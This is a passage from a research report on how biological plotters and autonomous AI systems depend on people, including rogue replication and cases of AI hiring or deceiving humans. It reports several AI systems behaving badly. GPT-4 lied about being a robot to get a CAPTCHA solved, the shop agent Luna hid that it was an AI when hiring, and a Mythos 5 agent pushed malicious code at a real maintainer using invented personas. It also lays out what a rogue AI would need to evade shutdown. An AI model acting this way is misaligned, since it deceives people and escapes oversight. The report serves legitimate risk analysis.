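It often takes an expert to supply that hint. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) recounts how two biologists spent nearly an hour correcting Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes research ideas. It had taken the target of the treatment they were seeking to be the drug itself. Once corrected, it proposed an approach their laboratory had never considered. The participants in Hong's trial had nobody to notice such mistakes.

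### A hidden helper or a gatekeeper

A group that can't do the bench work could pay a company to do it. Companies already outsource lab work for ordinary reasons. Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 biological targets, succeeding with 14, and the firms Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience made and tested them. Drug companies rely on contractors so heavily that, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), American firms could not quickly stop using Chinese ones.

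Plotters who hire a contract lab to help make a weapon don't need a secret helper, but they do need approval from a company with its own interests. A technician who joins a plot has as much reason to hide it as the plotters do. A company's scientist has colleagues, a manager and a job to protect, and the company keeps records of who ordered what. The company also has legal duties. American law, for instance, requires any laboratory holding certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register, and the FBI vets the people with access to them.

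Outsourcing helps a group only if the contract laboratory is likely enough to accept the job. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group's own staff have a 10 percent chance of completing a step, and a contract laboratory that took the job would have a 90 percent chance. If the laboratory turns away 95 percent of such clients, outsourcing cuts the group's chance to 4.5 percent. The group gains only if the laboratory accepts more than about 11 percent of them. A refusal can also end the plot if the laboratory reports the request.

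Cloud laboratories are also gatekeepers, because a company owns the robots and chooses its customers. A group could buy its own machines instead, but it would then need suppliers willing to sell to it and people to run the equipment.

A contract lab may miss misuse if it doesn't look closely at the work it is given. A contractor who sees only one harmless-looking piece of a project can become a deceived intermediary, with better equipment than most. Checking carefully is also expensive. Gammack, who heads a company that makes DNA to order, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible suppliers investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use when an order contains a sequence of concern. They sometimes turn down a sale as a result, and a less careful supplier may then win it.

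Screening by suppliers of synthetic DNA is the best documented, because the industry has done it for about two decades. Less is known about how contract laboratories check their clients. Much of the recent American law on these laboratories, such as the BIOSECURE Act, concerns which foreign companies are acceptable as suppliers, not which clients a laboratory should refuse.

### Screening rules in late 2026

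Screening has two parts. In *order screening*, the supplier compares the requested DNA or RNA with known dangerous sequences. In *customer screening*, it checks who is buying and whether they have a legitimate use for it.

In the United States, both began as voluntary practices. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and to software that private groups developed for suppliers a few years later. In 2024 the government adopted a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding, but a May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace it.

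The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone receiving federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a reason to act as gatekeepers too.

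The policy also partly automates the gatekeeper's role. Benchtop machines must not run any job that approved screening software has not authorised, so jobs are still screened when the machine is in the buyer's laboratory. The system does not take full effect until October 2027.

Britain has relied on its October 2024 screening guidance, which asks suppliers and buyers to follow good practice but doesn't compel them. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act included binding biosecurity duties for companies selling products such as synthetic DNA, but these won't apply unless the European Parliament and member states adopt them. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has since put £100 million of public funding into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will study the problem but does not regulate suppliers.

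Most of the dispute over the American policy is about whom it covers. It does not cover private companies and individuals who take no federal money. NTI, a security non-profit that campaigns for a broader law, expects that suppliers with both federally funded and other customers may screen everyone, but suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to bear the cost. A later administration could also change the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

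Two bills, one in the Senate and one in the House, would go further. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to make gene-synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 urging Congress to make screening compulsory. Their companies would benefit from such a law because it adds a check later in the pathway that doesn't depend on their own safeguards, but many biosecurity specialists want it too.

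An American screening law would still not apply abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers and argues for putting screening on the agenda of talks between the two governments. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the US acting alone, because many foreign suppliers may screen all their orders if they have to screen to sell to American buyers. That depends on how much American business they have.

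Supporters of screening also disagree about how much to expect from it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, with little added cost or delay for legitimate buyers. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and helped fund Hong's trial. In Wang Fang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

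## What would an AI acting on its own need people for?

Every principal in the cases so far was a person, a group or a state, so it had a legal identity and someone who could sign a form or open a door. An AI system acting on its own would start with neither, and would have to get them from people or find a way to do without them.

### Rogue replication

In the scenario that researchers call **rogue replication**, an AI system copies itself to new computers, gets the money and computing power to keep running, and evades shutdown. METR analysed it in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats it as a danger for any organisation that deploys AI agents, because agents the organisation thinks it has retired could continue as a self-sustaining population that nobody oversees.

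An AI could end up acting on its own because someone steals it, because it escapes from its developer, or because its owner lets it go. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) focus on the last case in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They describe an agent that pays its own costs and moves between computers without a person's help, so it keeps running even if its owner loses interest. They assume it keeps the goal its developer gave it, such as earning money. It could still cause autonomous harm, because an agent seeking revenue may find that crime pays better than the work its developer intended.

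METR has since examined whether AI models could start "rogue deployments" inside the companies that build them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. A model running unauthorised copies of itself on its developer's machines would hardly need to recruit anyone, since the company already provides the computers, electricity and technicians. Staff would matter mainly because they might notice it. Outside such a company, the system would have to meet six needs itself.

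### The six needs

| Need | Who could meet it | How the system might manage without them |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Clients who pay for work, money mules | Cryptocurrency that it earns or steals and spends directly |
| Computing power | An account holder who rents it | Compromised machines, or services that sell to anyone |
| Accounts with identity checks | An account holder | Services without such checks, or false identities |
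| A legal person to sign contracts or own a company | A company director or other front person | Dealings that need no enforceable contract |
| Repair of hardware | Technicians | Abandoning a faulty machine for another |
| Action in the physical world | Couriers, lab contractors and other hired hands | Robots, or a plan that stays online |

An AI system would depend less on money mules than a human thief does. A thief wants cash to spend in ordinary shops, but the system's main expense would be computing. Qu and colleagues point to a growing number of services that sell computing and access to AI models for cryptocurrency. The system could control a cryptocurrency wallet with a secret key and would not need a verified name. But money stolen from a bank would still have to pass through an account in somebody's name before it became cryptocurrency.

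The system could also earn enough to cover its own costs. Qu and colleagues say an agent can fund itself once its expected revenue covers the cost of running the model, its tools and servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about US$200 in a week, and a model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or US$168 for a full week. An agent with that income and that cost would roughly break even, but the two figures describe different systems, and the first comes from a LinkedIn post. In a 2025 test on real freelance projects, leading agents had low success rates, with one reported figure of 2.5 percent. Newer models may do better.

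Some AI agents already earn the money they need to run. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which agents hold their own wallets, issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay their costs, and create successors. Some still operate, while others have stopped. Qu and colleagues note that most such agents rely on a single source of income, usually novelty coins, so a single policy change by a platform can ruin them.

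How much human help an AI needs to get computing power depends on its size. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that leading models have become much better at copying a model onto compromised machines without human help. On simple targets built by the researchers, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year, excluding runs in which the model refused. The smaller models in the study need only one specialised processor, but few machines on the internet have a suitable one. The researchers also gave each model its target, whereas a real system would first have to find a suitable machine. The most capable models may need much more hardware, which is harder to steal unnoticed. Renting that much would probably mean dealing with a large provider that wants to know who its customers are.

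*Accounts with identity checks.* An AI acting on its own would keep needing new accounts as providers closed its old ones. Qu and colleagues describe survival as a race in which the system has to start new copies faster than others shut them down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system needs to keep 100 copies running and that providers close each account after a week. The system needs ten new accounts a week if each can support ten copies, and 100 if providers allow only one copy per account. Each account requires a real person's verified identity unless the system can use false identities or avoid the checks, so account holders could become a bottleneck in the same way as money mules.

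*A legal person.* No legal system recognises AI software as a legal actor, and courts look to developers, deployers and operators instead. A system that wanted to lease a building or own a company would need a person to sign. It could do some business without one, since programs on a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by thousands of computers) can hold funds and carry out agreements automatically. Stopping one such rogue program in 2016 required a disputed split of the whole network, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*. But these programs can't give anyone the right to occupy a building.

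Qu and colleagues discuss giving self-sustaining agents a limited legal personality, so that they could be sued or fined, or have their funds frozen. This would give the authorities a legal target, but it might also mean the system no longer needs a human front person. Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could let the people who release such agents escape blame.

*Hardware repair.* If an AI system rented computers, the provider's technicians would repair them, and if it hid on stolen machines, the owner's staff would. These people would serve the plan by doing their ordinary jobs, as postal workers did when they delivered the anthrax letters. The system would have to recruit technicians only if it had its own hardware. METR's evaluation protocol refers to early work on what AI systems would need in order to acquire, pay for and maintain their own specialised processors at scale.

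This kind of dependence would be hard to see, but it would limit the system's options. A system that relied on power stations and data centres could not harm the people who run them without endangering itself, unless it had first found a way to replace those people.

An AI acting on its own might need people to do things in the physical world. Some marketplaces already let AI agents hire people for errands. Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that sells drugs and pays contractors to distribute them. An agent whose plan was entirely online, such as supporting itself through fraud paid in cryptocurrency, might never need such help.

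### Counting hired people as part of the AI

METR's 2024 protocol counts a system as autonomous even if it hires or manipulates people, provided they aren't the bottleneck. The protocol therefore treats the help a system can obtain as part of the system's own capability.

This changes what a failed test means. If only a model's own actions count, a model that can't pass a bank's face check can't open an account. Under METR's definition, it counts as unable only if it also can't get someone to open one for it. That depends on whether it can find, persuade, pay and supervise a person. It can attempt all of this by text message, so lacking a body is not enough to rule out a harm.

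If nearly everyone an AI asks for help refuses, though, people are still the bottleneck and the system falls short of METR's definition. A test would therefore have to measure how often people agree and whether they finish the job. METR's sample tasks are computer work, ranging from short research questions to writing a program that spreads through a network, and none involves recruiting anyone. METR acknowledges that its tests would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using computers. Such a model might be the best at getting people to do things for it.

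METR also argues that reliability matters more for this kind of threat than occasional success. Gathering resources and becoming hard to shut down involve dozens of routine steps, and a system that succeeds at each step one time in ten would almost never complete them all. Under the formula for one-off plots, a system completes all 24 steps about 8 percent of the time if it succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, and about 79 percent of the time if it succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time. Some steps can be retried, which would raise both figures, but a bank that finds an application suspicious may not allow another.

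### Tests of the component skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tests. They cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and staying there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

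Two of the skills in RepliBench involve dealing with a business as a customer. One is getting through the "know your customer" checks that financial services require, which means passing as a person with a legal identity. The other is buying computing power from a cloud provider, which may involve similar checks. AISI doesn't publish a separate score for the identity checks, but it reports that the leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power and weaker at copying themselves and staying in place. So the steps that might bring a system into contact with people were not the ones where models did worst.

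That comparison is weak evidence about real banks and cloud providers because the tasks are simplified. A simplified identity check may leave out the hardest part, which is dealing with bank staff who can ask an unexpected question or look into a customer months later. In 2025, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to replicate without being told to.

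The hacking study, published in 2026, shows that models are quickly improving at the later, technical stages, where they had been weak, at least against easy targets. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) put agents in charge of online services that an automated process kept shutting down. It found a wide gap between the agents' ability to make copies and their ability to respond correctly under that pressure. A third 2026 result, about gatekeepers, comes from a test in which an agent had to publish a real app.

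In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete Apple's forms and submit it. People had to step in five times. Four of these interventions resulted from Apple's rules, the researchers' own requirement to approve the release, or a software crash. The fifth happened because the agent lost track of login details the researchers had already given it. The agent did nearly all the work, but it used credentials that people had supplied, and a person had to complete the login because Apple doesn't let software operate the dialog box that confirms it.

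Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", a rating of the evidence's quality and not of how likely replication is. They assessed two studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and did not include the 2026 results. One study found evidence that models could replicate, while the other, the RepliBench paper, found that they fell short. Neither showed a system overcoming a realistic series of challenges, such as acquiring resources, evading detection and expanding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats replication studies as evidence about component skills.

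### Would needing people hold it back?

One view is that dependence on people restrains an AI, because people are slow, refuse requests and notice when something is wrong. In the app test, the agent finished in 45 minutes and Apple took ten days to reply. But a delay does not necessarily limit output. An agent that submitted a hundred apps on the same day might get a hundred answers ten days later, unless the reviewers could not keep up or grew suspicious. Apple approved the app, which was harmless.

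People's refusal and suspicion are stronger reasons to expect that needing them would slow such a system down. A person who turns down a strange request does little to hinder the system, but a person who reports it may lead investigators to the system's accounts and funds. Nobody knows how well this would work, and METR lists the speed and effectiveness of society's response to a rogue agent among its open questions.

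The opposing view is that people are too cheap to hire and too easy to find for any of this to matter. Evidence from human principals supports this view for simple jobs. North Korea's remote workers and fraud gangs found identity lenders and couriers cheaply, sometimes without meeting them, and none of these jobs required the principal to appear in person. An AI system that could pay would probably find recruits too, and most of them might never learn that an AI had hired them.

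An AI that can hire people cheaply for errands may still struggle to meet its other needs. A director who signs for a company, or a technician who looks after its machines, stays in the role for months and has time to ask questions. The AI also can't offer the long offline relationships that hold many criminal networks together. For these jobs, it would need people who are willing, suitably placed and not curious, and they are much rarer than drivers.

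The two views therefore apply to systems of different sizes. A small model that ran on a few machines and paid in cryptocurrency might not need anyone to help it knowingly. A large one that wanted thousands of processors would need contracts, bank accounts and suppliers willing to keep serving it. Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud providers and governments would affect how common self-sovereign agents are, not whether they can exist. Even if they are right, that control could limit the harm such agents do. The limit may weaken as smaller models improve, because a system could then do more without a large supplier.

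Qu and colleagues suggest several defences, including tests that distinguish humans from machines. Any such test gives an AI system a reason to hire a human, so its usefulness depends on what that person has to provide. Criminals could hire people to solve CAPTCHAs for very little money. A check that ties each account to one legal identity is more expensive for the system to get around, because each person has only one legal identity to lend.

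## What happened when AI systems hired or deceived people?

In a few documented cases, AI systems have hired people, managed them or lied to them, usually with a good deal of human help.

The best-known case took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. To get past a CAPTCHA, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it wasn't and that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

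A researcher pointed GPT-4 to TaskRabbit, supplied the account and carried out the steps on the website, because the model couldn't use a browser. Many readers thought GPT-4 had come up with the idea of hiring somebody and had done so alone. The model did come up with the lie itself. The testers had told it to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse.

The job was also about the easiest to fill. For over a decade, spammers had been buying solved CAPTCHAs at a dollar or two per thousand, so the test is weak evidence of whether an AI could find a money mule or a technician.

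### Listings on RentAHuman

By 2026, an AI agent could hire people without a researcher clicking for it. RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace that opened in early February 2026, lets software post jobs for people and manage the payments. Researchers collected 303 listings from its first two weeks, and two people independently judged which ones raised a security concern. They agreed closely, with a score of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement.

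Programs posted 99 of the listings (32.7 percent) through software channels instead of the ordinary website. The researchers sorted 35 listings into six kinds of abuse.

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Median price (US$) | Most places on one listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts for someone else | 8 | 13 | 100 |
| Posing as someone else at work | 4 | 60 an hour | 1 |
| Checking a place, person or fact | 12 | 10 | 10 |
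| Manipulating social media | 5 | 1 | 500 |
| Help with login codes | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Referral and sign-up fraud | 5 | 4 | 50 |

The researchers put the median price at US$25 per worker, though in four of the six groups it was US$13 or less.

Some of this work resembles the work that North Korea's remote workers pay others to do. One listing offered a native English speaker US$60 an hour to pose as another professional in job interviews and daily team meetings. A related listing from the same poster received 72 applications. But the US$60 listing was posted through the website, so a person may well have written it.

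Most of the work could be done from anywhere, and only 14 listings required the worker to be at a particular place. In one of these, an account called "Clawdia" asked someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 7:30 p.m., holding a cold soft drink. The errand may have been a joke, but a worker who took it would have had no way to find out.

### Many applicants, little completed work

The 303 listings offered 12,049 places and drew 29,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing. But the site recorded only 0.8 percent of the places as filled, and 0.3 to 0.4 percent for listings posted by software.

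The study also reports that 97.4 percent of listings were filled, which can't be right. That would be 295 of the 303 listings, but only 37 were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no filled places. The 295 may be a count of places instead of listings, but that doesn't fit either, because 0.8 percent of 12,049 is about 96.

Someone may have done the work even when a place is listed as unfilled. One of the researchers applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof. Nobody accepted the application, so the poster got the follow without paying and the site recorded nothing. The researchers suspect that this happens often, but they tested it only once.

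The study is therefore good evidence that a program can attract willing people within days, but not that they finish the job. It also covers only the site's first two weeks, when many applicants may just have been curious, and more than half of the listings dated from the first five days.

### Did an AI decide to post them?

A job posted by software isn't necessarily an AI's idea, because a person can write a script that posts jobs or tell an AI assistant to post one.

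The researchers found several signs of automation. The median gap between consecutive listings was four minutes on the software channels and about 34 minutes on the website. The busiest software account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". Some listings included instructions for workers to send their results to an address that only a program would read.

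This is strong evidence that nobody was typing each listing by hand, but much weaker evidence about who chose the goal, because a person's script and an AI agent pursuing its own plan could leave the same traces. One account offered US$90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." An AI agent probably wrote that, but its owner may have told it to.

The share of automated listings could also be higher than 32.7 percent, since an agent can register as an ordinary website user. Workers had even less information about who was posting than the researchers did, because the site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including all those that came from programs.

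The researchers then tested whether simple screening would have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules that checked the wording, price and number of places, and ran them over all 303 listings. The rules flagged 52 of them, or 17.2 percent, and the two judges had marked all but one of the 52 as abusive. (That makes 51 abusive listings, more than the 35 in the table, so the judges evidently had concerns about some listings that fitted none of the six groups.)

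The result probably overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after reading and labelling the same listings. Posters who knew about the rules could also reword their offers to avoid them. Still, the site apparently screened nothing at the time, and some offers were blatant, such as a request for 100 accounts with a shared password.

### An AI that manages a shop

An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells candles, games and books. The shop belongs to Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI agents run real businesses. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company gave Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, US$100,000 and a corporate credit card.

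Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to Andon Labs, as quoted by Blockworks. It also advertised for shop staff, interviewed applicants and hired two. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that the shop opened on 1 April and that Luna had hired three people by August.

Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one applicant apologised for not being able to see Luna's face because the camera was off, Luna admitted to being an AI without a face, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarises Andon Labs' own post, says Luna didn't disclose that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring.

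If that summary is accurate, Luna hid that it was an AI for the same reason GPT-4 did in the TaskRabbit test. But the applicants lost less than a fraudster's courier would, because the job was real and a real company backed it.

### What Luna got wrong

Luna ordered far too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the weekend rush. It also told reporters the shop could make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop had lost about US$13,000 by the time of Bloomberg's April report. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited an SFGate reporter's finding that the shop had no customers and was still losing money fast.

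Luna's handling of an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts is more relevant to harmful plans. Luna had written an attendance policy but had forgotten it, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). It decided to dismiss the worker only after Andon Labs' staff prompted it to compare the worker's record with its handbook, and it then left the conversation with the worker to a human. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Andon Labs said a human manager would probably have acted sooner.

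One of the remaining employees told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". Ynet quotes other workers who found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

Anyone who relies on other people has to notice when they don't turn up. A fraud gang would lose victims if its courier were late for three jobs out of four, and a laboratory project could fail. Luna could watch its employees through security cameras and message them at any time, but it let the problem continue until somebody stepped in. An AI system acting on its own would have no company staff to remind it.

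Andon Labs has seen a similar weakness in another of its agents, Vendo, which it let about 25 Fortune journalists use to order supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once, and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It refused to buy firearms, and refused again when one editor backed up a request with a forged letter. The lost orders suggest that managing many errands at once may be harder for these systems than finding people to run them. This weakness could fade as models improve, and a principal could also work around it by giving each errand to a separate agent.

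### What the founders did for it

Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that AI agents were running real businesses "without a single human decision-maker". That is roughly true of daily decisions at the shop Andon Market. The shop's post *On Running a Real Business*, published in the name of its AI agent, Luna, says that Luna makes dozens of these decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck.

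But people had already done a lot before Luna could decide anything. Andon Labs obtained the permits and signed a three-year lease at US$7,500 a month, a total of US$270,000, or nearly three times Luna's budget. The staff are legally the company's employees, with guaranteed pay, and it sorts out their wages when Luna cancels a shift.

Andon Labs says it made these arrangements to protect the workers, so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone. The arrangements also gave Luna advantages in hiring that a rogue system would lack. An applicant who looked up the employer would have found a registered company that workers could sue for unpaid wages.

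The company's café in Stockholm started similarly. Its lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. The café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. This is fair evidence that an AI can do a recruiter's job, at least when a company has already handled the legal requirements.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, AI systems that UK AISI was testing tried to deceive people they had not hired. AISI had run a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

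Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Many of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the 19 are not independent pieces of evidence.

An AI agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project, where the maintainer decided which code to accept. The agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

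SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) relays a Reuters interview with Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who spotted the code and warned the maintainer. The agent then used two accounts to argue with him in public, posing in one as an ordinary user who had reviewed the change. Demir didn't realise that he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He then examined the code in an isolated environment, with some help from Claude, and confirmed that he had been right.

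The invented users did work for which a human fraudster might have needed accomplices, such as the caller who poses as the grandchild's lawyer in a grandparent scam. The AI could do without accomplices because opening an account on the site required an email address but no proof of legal identity. One agent left behind accounts with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them.

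AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Projects with a busier maintainer, or without someone like Demir, might have fared worse.

### How far to trust the incident as evidence

AISI had created unusual conditions. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, as it often does to find out the most a model can do. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve by legitimate means, but agents behaved this way in some runs without the mistake. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

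It was also unclear whether the agent knew that its targets were real. AISI's researchers studied this by rebuilding the episode as a simulation, and published the results in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Telling it plainly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't lower the rate of attacks, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026).

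The model was right that the targets in these later experiments were simulated, even if its reasons were bad. But it had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

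In a separate analysis published the same day, Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the original record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83 percent measures how often the model began the attack once it had reached that point; the chance that a fresh run would end in an attack is much lower.

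Neither analysis is independent, since AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model. AISI said in August that it planned to work with METR on an outside review and was still deciding what the review would cover.

### Who supplied the money, the identity and the legal cover

The table compares the four cases. Legal cover means a person or company that can sign contracts and answer for what happens.

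| Case | What people did | Money | Identity | Legal cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test | Solved a CAPTCHA | The testers | The testers' account | The testers |
| RentAHuman | Applied for small jobs | Unknown | An account on the site, and for some jobs the worker's own identity | Unknown |
| Andon Market | Painted and staffed a shop | Andon Labs | Luna's own name, backed by Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
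| AISI incident | Refused to approve code | None needed | Invented by the agent | None |

The AISI agent is the only one known to have supplied its own identity, and it failed. It had also picked a difficult target, because the maintainer gained nothing by agreeing and a bystander could inspect the code. The TaskRabbit worker, by contrast, had a fee to earn and no reason to investigate the customer.

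Legal cover seems to matter more the longer the work lasts. On RentAHuman, thousands of people applied for small jobs from posters they knew nothing about, and some may have risked prosecution for a few dollars. But the only people in these cases known to have worked for an AI for months were employed by an ordinary company. An AI system without a company could perhaps offer higher pay instead, though nobody has tested how much more it would have to offer.

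The RentAHuman listings are the hardest to interpret because nobody outside the site knows who paid for them. If a person paid for each one, the listings are evidence of people using AI to hire workers. An agent that paid from its own cryptocurrency wallet would be much closer to the self-funding systems that Qu and colleagues describe.

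## Can the person on the spot be replaced?

Luna could interview shop staff from anywhere, but somebody still had to go to Andon Market and paint the walls. Physical-presence steps, which need a body or a machine at a particular place, look like the hardest part of a harmful plan to carry out without people. In late 2026 machines still fail at most errands in unfamiliar places, but a principal who loses one errand-runner can usually find another person to do the job.

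### What presence supplies

Presence can supply six different things, and some are much easier to replace than others.

| What the person supplies | Could a machine do it? | Could another person do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Often | Nearly anyone there |
| Carrying | Partly, by drone | Nearly anyone |
| Entering | Rarely | Anyone, unless the place is guarded |
| Handling | Simple objects only | Anyone, for crude work |
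| Repairing | Hardly at all | Trained people |
| Passing as someone who belongs there | No | Easy at a front door, hard at a secure site |

*Observing* often doesn't require sending anybody, because an AI agent can ask people who are already there. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes agents that do this, such as an insurer's agent that asks a driver to photograph a dented car. One user's agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about their ingredients. Drones can observe places where nobody will answer the phone.

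Machines can also do some of the *carrying*. Drones attacked cargo ships off Romania and Bulgaria in 2026 and killed some of the people on board, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Türkiye hariç Avrupa'da sabotaj haritası! Rusya'nın gölgesi 17 ülkeye uzandı*. But a large ship in the open is easier for a drone to reach than the indoor places where most errands end.

Delivery companies can also do the carrying. The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026) recounts how parcels sent from Lithuania in 2024 caught fire at DHL warehouses in Germany, Poland and Britain. DHL staff moved them without knowing what was inside, as postal workers did with the anthrax letters. But the plot still needed people besides the delivery staff, and prosecutors later charged at least 20 people in Lithuania and Poland.

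Machines are furthest from replacing people at *passing as someone who belongs there*. People accept a fraud courier at a pensioner's door, or an identity lender at a drug-testing clinic, as having a reason to be there. A humanoid robot on the doorstep would attract attention.

### Robots in unfamiliar places

Robots work best in places people have set up for them. During a ten-month pilot at BMW's South Carolina plant in 2025, a humanoid robot built by Figure moved more than 90,000 metal parts, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW had put up extra safety barriers and improved the factory's 5G coverage.

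Homes are harder for robots. In September 2026 Figure reported sending robots into 30 houses they had never seen, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Without Figure's pretraining on data about human behaviour, the same hardware completed only 9 percent. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent researchers have reviewed them. At a 56 percent success rate, a plan that needed three such tasks in a row would work about 18 percent of the time, assuming the failures were independent.

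Results depend heavily on how narrow the task is. Sunday, another robot maker, claims 99.1 percent success at folding laundry in places its robot had not seen before. But *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested general-purpose robot software on tasks that need common sense, and no system succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on any task. In *Look Before You Move* (2026), a real mobile robot that had to navigate to an object and pick it up succeeded 38 percent of the time.

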